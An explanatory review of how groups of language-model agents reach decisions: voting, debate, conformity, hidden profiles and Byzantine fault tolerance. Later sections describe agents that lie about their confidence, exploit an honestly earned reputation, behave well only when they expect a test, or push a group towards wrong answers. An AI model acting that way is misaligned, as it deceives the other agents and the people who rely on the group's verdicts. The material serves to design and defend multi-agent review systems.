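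Suppose reviewers A, B and C start with estimates of 90%, 20% and 40% that a piece of code will fail. A is right, because it ran the code and saw it fail. But when the reviewers revise their estimates, A and C each give half the weight to B's estimate and half to their own, while B gives 80% to its own and 10% to each of the others.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% | 40% |
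| After round 1 | 55% | 29% | 30% |
| After round 2 | 42% | 31.7% | 29.5% |
| After round 3 | 36.9% | 32.5% | 30.6% |
| Eventually | 32.9% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

The final figure is (90 + 5 × 20 + 40)/7, so B's first estimate counts five times as much as A's or C's. A member's influence is the sum of the weights it gets from all members, including itself, each multiplied by the influence of the member giving it. B's influence is 5/7, which equals 5/7 × 0.8 + 1/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.5.

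If A and B swapped places, so that the others listened mostly to A, the group would settle on 72.9%, even though the evidence was the same. A member that never revises its estimate has even more power, because everyone who listens to it eventually moves all the way to that estimate, unless another member also never revises. Titled agents that hold their position while others give way have some of this power.

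Group members in DeGroot's model exchange only numbers, but a language model agent can also read that agent A's test failed and give A's view more weight. Whether discussion helps depends largely on how often agents use such evidence to decide how much weight to give each other.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep senior or eloquent experts from deciding a group's conclusions. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends them a summary without names, typically giving the median answer, the spread and the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their answers in private, and after a few rounds the coordinator reports the median.

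In a Delphi exercise, anonymity prevents experts from giving an answer extra weight because of who gave it. But the summary of each round still shows them where most of the group stands, and they may move towards the middle without having learned anything new. Agreement in the final round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among first answers.

### Why discussion may add nothing on average

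Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, discussion leaves agents' average belief in the correct answer unchanged. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer equals that colour's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

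Suppose each of five agents has 10 balls, of which 4 stand for the correct answer. On average, two of the five agents answer correctly. Each agent then adds two correct balls and three wrong ones, so its belief in the correct answer stays at (4 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 40%. If four agents answer correctly, the belief rises to 53%, and if none do, it falls to 27%. These gains and losses cancel out on average.

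In general, let p be the belief in the correct answer, S the number of balls and n the number of answers read. The expected belief after the round is

(p × S + n × p) / (S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale.

The result concerns each agent's belief, and the final vote can become less accurate even if the average belief stays the same. For example, if five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote on their first answers is right 94.2% of the time. If discussion always makes them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 80% of the time, because agents who all give the same answer can't outvote each other's mistakes.

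Agents tend to converge during discussion. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents judge other models' answers. On one test of difficult judgements, the agents' verdicts varied widely at first, but by the second discussion round the agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong.

### What breaks the argument

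The proof applies only if agents treat right and wrong answers alike. If correct answers come with better arguments and agents recognise those arguments as better, belief in the correct answer rises on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that it also rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. If wrong answers are more persuasive, belief in the correct answer falls.

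Each agent must also start the round with the same belief as the average of the agents it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when models differ. A weak model that reads stronger ones tends to improve, while a strong model that reads weaker ones may get worse. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale if all agents read one another and all the urns hold the same number of balls. The condition can also fail when agents read only some of the others, because identical agents that read different neighbours soon hold different beliefs.

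Discussing in rounds also assumes that agents answer in proportion to their beliefs. An agent that always gives the answer it thinks most likely makes a 40% belief look like certainty to the others. Discussion then strengthens whichever answer led at the start, whether or not it is right.

The model also does not account for new facts, such as a test result that only one agent has seen. It does not require errors to be independent, however, because correlated errors increase the difference between lucky and unlucky rounds without changing the average.

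Hu and colleagues proved the opposite under different assumptions. In their model, each agent interprets the task through some underlying idea and treats the other responses as evidence about which idea is correct. They assume that the correct idea fits the task best and makes correct answers more likely, and that at least one first response clearly reflects it. They also assume that agents' responses are independent given the idea. Under these conditions, the answer reached after discussion is more accurate than a vote on the first answers.

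The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which ensure that the available evidence favours the truth. It is also doubtful that agents remain independent once they have read one another's responses. Hu and colleagues' results show that the conditions can fail. On BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 81.8% with a plain vote to 74.0% after discussion. On LLMBar, however, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows its instructions, discussion raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 77.8% to 81.8%.

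*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the two theories as complementary. That seems right, because each can be valid, depending on whether the agents can recognise good reasoning on the task.

### Votes and discussions on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues also ran discussions on the seven tests they had used for voting, again with five copies of one small 2024 model at a time. The table shows average accuracy.

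| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

With Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of open discussion scored 76%. On the other five tests together, discussion scored slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.1%. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven tests. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so small differences mean little.

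The individual agents' accuracy fits the martingale theory on some tasks but not on others. It barely changed from round to round on medicine and common sense. But on formal logic, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth, and on arithmetic, they averaged 81% alone and 54% in the first recorded round of discussion. A neutral process should not produce such large drops, so discussion apparently made the agents less accurate on these tasks.

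Some early evidence in favour of discussion may come from errors in extracting the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract Qwen's answers to school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%, but voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told the agents to use a fixed format. They repeated four of the tests with GPT-4, and the scores for discussion and voting stayed within about 1.5 points of each other.

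### Voting or consensus, more agents or more rounds

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the decision rule while keeping the rest of the set-up as similar as possible. Three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles discussed each question. Under a voting rule, they talked for three rounds before their first vote. Under a consensus rule, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once agreement reached the required level, which ranged from a majority to unanimity.

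The table gives scores out of 100. The voting column leaves out approval ballots, which often failed to produce a winner.

| Task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: harder knowledge questions | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA: specialist science | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0: answering from a passage | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
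| StrategyQA: several steps of reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR: murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that repeated checking catches factual errors, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. But two of the three reasoning results offer little support for voting. StrategyQA shows almost no difference, and the very large gap on MuSR arose partly because the small model failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. The larger Llama 3 70B did not have this problem, and its gap was much smaller. With that model, discussion beat a single agent in only a few cases.

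Groups that voted also held longer discussions, averaging 3.38 rounds against 1.42 for groups that sought consensus, so the comparison between the rules is partly one between long and short discussions.

Consensus did better on the SQuAD questions whose answer was not in the passage, and stricter consensus did better still. A group that needs broad agreement before it answers is less likely to make something up, which is useful where accepting a false answer would be harmful. However, scores were much lower on questions that did have an answer.

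In a separate test on StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of agents and rounds from one to ten. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds before the vote, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth round. The researchers also asked agents to challenge a finished answer. On StrategyQA, showing the agents the earlier discussion cut the rate of challenges by 60%, which suggests that a reviewer who has read the whole argument is a poor choice for a final independent check.

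### Newer results

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain = H × R + Z × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the correct answer but the vote picks a wrong one, and R is the fraction of these that the agents get right after discussion. Z is the share on which no agent starts with the correct answer, and I is the fraction of these that the agents get right after discussion. V is the share that the vote gets right before discussion, and L is the fraction of these that the agents get wrong after discussion.

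Suppose a vote is right on 80% of questions, a minority of agents has the correct answer on 12%, and no agent has it on 8%. If discussion recovers 30% of the minority cases and 5% of the cases where no agent was right, it adds 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 percentage points. But if it also changes one in twenty of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones, it loses the same 4 points. When the vote is already accurate, discussion therefore helps only if it rarely overturns correct answers.

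Zhao and colleagues found little benefit from discussion with Qwen2.5-3B. With the newer Qwen3-4B, four agents in discussion averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent samples using a similar amount of computation. Most of that gain came from one test of 60 questions about moral scenarios, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven tests was about 0.8 points.

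*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed discussions among open-weight models on medical, financial, ethical and other questions. Overall, the group moved from a wrong first majority to a correct final answer in 20.7% of discussions, and from a correct first majority to a wrong final answer in 3.6%. On ethical questions, however, 3.3% of discussions improved and 12.3% got worse.

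That overall result is much more favourable than Choi and colleagues', but it doesn't show that agents listened to correct minorities. A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of discussions and failed to do so in 13.5%. Many of the improvements must therefore have had another source, probably new reasoning or documents that agents looked up. On two tests that require combining facts from several sources, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

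Pitre and colleagues also compared 3,211 discussions that failed with 500 that succeeded. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature consensus occurred in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and a misreading of the question persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw the others' answers. A language model labeled the discussions, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample. The comparison does not prove that premature consensus caused the failures.

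These comparisons mostly use small or medium-sized models. Some evidence on stronger models comes from Anthropic, which had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, share a forum and review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the code that the independent agents were assigned to search. Within that code, the group and the independent agents found a similar number of flaws per token.

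Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a company could reasonably use both methods. However, this was a search task, so a flaw that one agent found still counted if another missed it. When a group has to settle on a single verdict, an agent that finds a flaw must also maintain its position against the agents that missed it.

### Giving in to the majority

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published experiments in which people made a simple judgment after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares language models with that figure.

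*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the others' wrong one.

| What the other models answered | MMLU: general knowledge | GPQA: hard science | SimpleQA: recalling facts |
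|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave the same wrong answer, one was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four were wrong and sounded certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four were wrong and gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, and abandoning those is reasonable. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when only one other model disagreed. When four wrong models disagreed, the model still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

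Larger models were no less likely to conform. Models conformed less on subjects they knew well, and most when an answer was hard to check, such as a date or a number recalled from memory. This suggests that in code review, an agent is more likely to drop an objection based on general suspicion than one based on a line of code it can reread.

Current frontier models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested, especially when the suggested answer was close to the model's own. A group might therefore drift a long way through a series of small, plausible changes. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for one small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model, so a company needs to test the models it uses.

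Huang and colleagues, who ran the clinical pipeline with the senior doctor, found that a majority could sway the outcome of repeated discussions even when the moderator initially disagreed with the majority.

Giving in to the majority is often sensible. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a lone dissenter is 64 times as likely to be wrong as right. But a vote changed to match the majority no longer adds independent evidence, which defeats the purpose of a strict approval threshold. Suppose all five code reviewers must approve a change, each approves 25% of bad changes, and a lone objector always gives in. Four initial approvals are then enough, and the share of bad changes accepted rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. If two objectors also give in when the other three approve, a simple majority is enough and the share rises to 10.4%.

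### When each agent knows something different

Sometimes a vote is certain to pick the wrong option, and agents can find the right one only by discussing what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between repair A and repair B. All of them know three advantages of A and one of B, and each also knows one further advantage of B that the others don't. Every agent counts three advantages for A and two for B, so a first vote is unanimous for A. Together, however, they know five advantages of B, so B is the better choice if all the advantages matter equally.

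Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the test in 1985, and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes the later research on human groups. None of the agents has enough information to prefer B, so better weights or more votes cannot help. The agents have to exchange facts. Hidden profiles are also the clearest exception to the martingale argument, because a message can contain evidence its reader did not have.

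Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices between two options, such as which candidate to hire or which property to buy. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the choices themselves were easy.

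The weaker groups were right less than half the time, worse than guessing between the two options, because the facts they all had pointed to the wrong one and discussion rarely overcame them. To correct this, an agent has to realise that its private fact matters and mention it, and the others have to take it seriously even though they already seem to agree. Anthropic notes that human groups often fail at the same points.

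*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) sets two conditions for a fair test of this kind. A single agent with all the facts should succeed at least 80% of the time, and agents with only their own share should succeed at most 20% of the time before any discussion. Groups of language models often failed under these conditions. *Consilience* (2026) summarises that work as finding persistent failures across 15 models, with neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicting success. In Anthropic's later test, groups of more intelligent models performed better, but even the best groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

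Telling agents to trust others more is risky. In another Anthropic test, where agents had to notice that one of their sources was lying, trust was the problem. It would be safer to have each agent list the facts it holds, with their sources, before any of them states a preference. The others could then check an unfamiliar fact instead of deciding whether to believe the agent that reported it.

### Private first answers and limited contact

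Discussions can lose useful differences between agents before the first round ends. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard set-up, the first agent proposed an answer and the others often made only small improvements to it. When all three agents drafted answers separately before talking, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

Limiting contact further raised accuracy more, by 7.4 points, when the agents exchanged no messages and saw only one another's solutions from the previous turn. Telling agents to be critical raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but this gain was unreliable. Letting them share reasoning but not final answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. These results come from one small model and one set of questions.

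In Choi and colleagues' experiments, letting each agent read only some of the other agents' responses made little difference after two rounds. If agents first answer privately, a company can also keep those answers and compare a vote on them with the result of the discussion. If the two differ, someone should find out which argument changed the outcome.

### Resisting wrong answers without rejecting right ones

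A developer can tell agents to stand firm, but this tends to make them ignore good advice too. Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of reducing conformity. They measured the share of correct answers that a model kept when the others were unanimously wrong (resistance) and the share of its mistakes that it corrected when the others were unanimously right (receptivity).

The strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect before committing itself, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. If both kinds of change matter equally, the method helps overall only when the agent is right and the group wrong about twice as often as the reverse. Among good agents with independent errors, the reverse is far more common. A company that fears false acceptances might still use the method for its code reviewers, because an agent that wrongly keeps an objection causes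 only delay.

Working through the question before answering was the only method that could improve both resistance and receptivity. On MMLU subjects where models could derive the answer themselves, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it improved one but worsened the other, as the other methods did. Reasoning helps when it gives the agent a separate way to check the answer, which it can't do for a fact the model doesn't recall.

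### Hiding the count and knowing when to stop

The evidence for hiding vote counts is indirect. Hussain and Nielbo found that four wrong models were more persuasive than one, so hiding the counts might protect a correct minority, but it might also remove useful information when the majority is right. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) instead shows every agent the previous round's winning answer, partly because small models have difficulty identifying the group's current position.

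Choi and colleagues also steered agents towards the majority. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In another, they copied the majority answer 30% of the time. These changes mostly undid the harm caused by discussion. They raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to between 75% and 76%, compared with 76.9% from voting without discussion.

Hiding the total does nothing if agents can count the responses themselves. To hide it, the system would have to show each distinct answer only once, with the best argument for it. That seems most worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences and a lone objection may be right.

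Stopping early can save computation. Hu and colleagues looked at how many of their seven agents were right on each question in a test, and compared the distribution of these numbers from one round to the next. They ended the discussion once the distribution had changed very little for two rounds in a row. Their method stopped after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all ten rounds.

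The method requires knowing which agents are right, so a company cannot apply it directly to new cases. The company could instead use past cases to choose a sensible number of rounds, or end the discussion when agents stop changing their answers. Once answers are stable, more discussion is unlikely to change them, but the group may have settled on a mistake or still be divided.

### Giving checked answers more influence

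Discussion would help most if agents kept their correct answers. To measure how much, Choi and colleagues fixed each agent's answer once it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average reached 82.9%, six percentage points above the vote. Real systems don't have the answer key this requires, but a good test or checker can partly replace it.

In *Adaptive Coopetition*, Huang, Miin and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to score each agent's progress on hard mathematics problems. In each round, an agent either merged its work with the best-scoring reasoning from another agent or asked high-scoring agents for criticism. DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o solved 54% of the problems when they worked together this way. Single models that corrected themselves and agents in an ordinary discussion solved 37% to 44%.

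In a run on 2,000 problems, agents that merged their work switched from wrong to right 1,016 times and from right to wrong 102 times. A neutral discussion lacks this net shift toward correct answers. However, the comparison did not include a plain vote or a system that picked the highest-scoring answer, so it cannot show how much the discussion itself contributed.

Zhao and colleagues measure the weight of checked evidence in votes. If four agents support a wrong answer and one supports the right answer, the evidence for the right answer must be worth more than three votes for that answer to win, assuming the model had no initial preference. A failed security test should easily be worth that much, but an agent's statement that it is very sure should not be, since Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident during discussion even when they were wrong.

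Developers can also train agents to evaluate what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that if training makes an agent's private assessment favour the truth, its expected belief in the correct answer rises during discussion. A company can measure whether this happens on its own code by counting how often its reviewers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong on past changes. If switches from right to wrong are as common as switches from wrong to right, the company should use the first votes and run more tests with the saved computation.

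## Faulty and dishonest agents in the group

The reviewers described so far make mistakes, but they all try to judge the change correctly. A reviewer may instead be broken, or may serve someone who wants a bad change accepted. The decision rule then determines how much damage that reviewer can do.

### One reviewer that always approves

Suppose one of the five reviewers approves every change, whether because of a software fault or on purpose. A majority then needs only two approvals from the other four, each of which independently has a 25% chance of approving a bad change. The chance that none of them approves it is 0.75^4, or 31.6%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75^3, or 42.2%. The bad change gets through in the remaining 26.2% of cases, compared with 10.4% when all five reviewers are honest.

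If the company requires four approvals, at least three of the other four agents must approve. Exactly three do so 4.7% of the time and all four 0.4% of the time, so the rule accepts 5.1% of bad changes, up from 1.6%. In general, if f agents always approve, a k-of-n rule needs only k − f approvals from the n − f honest agents.

| Approvals required | Bad changes accepted: all honest | One always approves | Two always approve | Good changes accepted: all honest | One always rejects |
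|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.4% | 26.2% | 57.8% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 15.6% | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 32.8% | 0% |

A higher threshold protects against an agent that always approves, but it gives more power to one that always rejects. An agent can also block a group without voting. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an agent that kept making excuses often delayed a meeting beyond the requested week, because the task did not specify how many participants were enough.

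A company that suspects one reviewer of approving everything, but doesn't know which, may want a stricter threshold. At κ = 10, requiring four approvals is best when all five reviewers are honest. If one of them always approves, that rule has an expected loss of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for requiring all five. The company can also try to identify that reviewer by mixing in changes with known flaws, since an honest reviewer would approve five of these in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. This won't expose an agent that behaves well whenever it expects a test.

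### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

These sums assume that a reliable program collects the votes. Without one, the agents have to tell one another their verdicts, and a dishonest agent can send "approve" to some and "reject" to others. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way. The term comes from a 1982 paper about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack. A protocol for Byzantine agreement guarantees that all honest members settle on the same value, and that if they all started with the same value, they keep it.

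In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group whose members can't sign their messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. To see why three members can't tolerate one, suppose A announces a verdict to B and C. If A is honest, an honest member must adopt A's verdict, and any two honest members must always agree. B hears "approve" from A, but C reports that A told it "reject". B can't tell whether A sent different messages or C is lying, so it has to approve in case A is honest. But if A did send different messages, C has to reject for the same reason, and two honest members disagree.

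The argument extends to larger groups. If a group of 3f members could tolerate f Byzantine members, three members could each simulate f members of that group and so tolerate one Byzantine member, which is impossible, as just shown.

A fourth member, D, makes agreement possible. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two true reports and one false one. If A sent different messages, B, C and D are all honest, so they have the same three reports and reach the same majority. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, note that exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

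Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit for announcements like this one. C can show B a "reject" that only A could have signed. This exposes A, and the honest members can then use a default.

Without signatures, five reviewers can tolerate one Byzantine member, but tolerating two requires seven reviewers. Many companies don't need a Byzantine agreement protocol, though. If a trusted program receives each vote once and shows everyone the same list, no reviewer can send different votes to different readers. The protocol matters more when the agents belong to several organisations and none of them will let another's program count the votes.

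Agents can agree on a false value. If every honest reviewer misses a flaw and starts with "approve", the protocol requires them all to end with "approve".

The guarantee also depends on at most f members being faulty. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour can spread between agents, or appear in many copies at once when something in a shared environment triggers it. Five reviewers built on one model could all become faulty, and no f below five covers that case.

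### Whether language models manage to agree

Agents left to talk won't necessarily follow a suitable procedure, even though the theorem shows that one exists. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents ran on small Qwen3 models and had no reason to prefer any number. Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent agreeing on one of the group's starting numbers. When no dishonest agents were present, telling the larger model that there might be some lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

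When the researchers added dishonest agents, groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result. Running out of time is a tolerable failure if the default is to leave things as they are.

Anand and Pappas tried a classical remedy with 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. Before the agents saw one another's numbers, software removed the six highest and six lowest. With four dishonest agents present, the honest ones agreed in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the filter. However, the dishonest agents were pushing towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that values inside the honest range could get past it.

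This kind of filter also can't distinguish a lie from an accurate but unusual report. In the earlier example, three reviewers put the chance of failure at 90%, 20% and 40%, and only the first had run the code. Removing the highest and lowest estimates leaves 40% and discards the 90% estimate, the only one based on a test.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, use confidence to decide whom to believe. Their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), works as follows:

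1. Each agent answers the question, and the system attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. Either the agent states this number, or a probe estimates it from the model's hidden states.
2. Each agent sees the answers and confidence of the agents it can communicate with. It adopts another agent's answer if that answer has higher confidence than its own.
3. The system averages the confidence of the agents behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

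In one example, about the price of fairground rides, six agents answered 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each. Another agent gave the correct answer, 6, with a confidence of 0.656, and its answer won.

The main tests used seven agents, six of which counted as faulty. When every agent could communicate with every other, the version with probes brought all seven to the right answer on every question in both mathematics and safety assessment. The version with stated confidence reached a final accuracy of 90% in mathematics and 30% in safety assessment. The two versions ran on different models, so the type of confidence may not explain the whole difference.

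Zheng and colleagues present this as going far beyond the classical limit of one third, but their faulty agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that followed the procedure and did not try to deceive. The theorem behind that limit allows for members that do anything at all. Each test also had only ten questions, chosen so that the stronger model would usually be right and the weaker one wrong. The results show that good confidence estimates can help a correct minority prevail, but not that a group can reach the right answer when six of its seven members lie.

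Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, repeated the test with an agent that lied about its confidence, always claiming the maximum of 1. It answered 30 common-sense questions alongside six honest agents running on GPT-5 and GPT-4o. With everyone communicating, the group's average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%, because agents adopt the most confident answer they see in the second step of CP-WBFT.

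Stronger models did no better. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem from a mathematics competition on their own, but were right 10% of the time after an exchange with three dishonest agents under CP-WBFT.

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the other answers itself and ignore the confidence their senders claim. The agent discards up to three answers that it scored below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With this change, the honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents stayed at 93%. The method relies on agents recognising good answers, and an overconfident agent could discard correct ones. The tests also covered only one fairly simple kind of dishonesty.

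### Abusing weight that was honestly earned

A good record is harder to fake than a claim of confidence, but an agent can earn one honestly and then misuse it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which every language model seller planned to exploit its reputation near the end, without being told to.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three dishonest agents with high reputations outvote seven honest ones on a geometry problem. With log-odds weights, this can happen even when the agents' past accuracy isn't very different. Three agents with 95% accuracy have a combined weight of 8.83, while seven with 75% accuracy have 7.69.

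*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in discussions. One agent defended a wrong answer for ten rounds, and the researchers counted how often honest agents gave up a correct answer. In some versions, the agents first answered ten questions with known answers, and the system then told everyone how much to trust each agent.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores, bad agent wrong in the test | Fixed scores, bad agent right in the test | Same, plus random checks later |
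|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Scores fixed after an initial test worked well against an agent that was wrong from the start. They did far more harm than having no scores when an agent answered honestly during the test and dishonestly afterwards. Checking a random 20% of later questions and updating the scores undid most of the damage, though three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. This was a worst case, because the bad agent knew which questions were the test and the other agents were instructed to follow those with high scores. Still, a company that weights its reviewers should keep checking them at times they can't predict.

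Zhang and colleagues' MiniRep system evaluates each agent's current answer as well as its record, and caps the total weight of agents that share a model. With three dishonest agents out of ten, it scored 62.0% on competition mathematics, against 54.4% for the best alternative. But its lead was nearly the same when every agent was honest, so much of its advantage probably comes from evaluating answers better in general. On programming tasks, it was only 0.2 points ahead under attack and 1.8 points behind without an attack.

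### Stubborn agents and where they sit

An agent that takes part in a discussion can also change other agents' votes. Abedini and colleagues describe this influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which extends DeGroot's averaging by permanently pulling each agent towards its own first opinion. An agent that never changes its opinion therefore can't win everyone over completely, as it could under DeGroot's averaging alone.

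Suppose one of six agents never changes its opinion, and each of the others settles on an opinion that is half its own first opinion and half what it hears. If the stubborn agent is a hub through which all messages pass, its opinion makes up 58% of the group's average final opinion. Its share is 31% if everyone talks to everyone, and 23% if it can talk only to an honest hub.

In experiments with six models, honest agents gave up correct answers 65% of the time when the stubborn agent was the hub, 33% when everyone talked to everyone and 24% when the hub was honest. The order is as predicted, but the close match with the shares in the model is partly luck, because the rates and shares don't measure quite the same thing. Moving from four agents to eight generally helped but did not fully offset the advantage of being the hub.

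An older and widely cited result appears to favour central control. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first posted in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The systems wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and compared texts. Average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next.

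The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the one that produced the final result, so the findings apply only to bad workers under an honest supervisor. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same work. Adding an agent to inspect messages and telling the others to challenge what they receive recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two of the more vulnerable systems.

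### Spotting a liar without silencing a dissenter

A company would depend less on scores and thresholds if its agents could work out for themselves who is unreliable. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether an agent could do this. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable.

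Anthropic compared the agent's decisions with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout as soon as its contradictions with two others show that it is the liar. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models generally recovered more of the gap between the two policies.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studied repeated negotiations that included a covert adversary. The other agents identified the adversary within a few games, but without guidance, this did not significantly improve their results.

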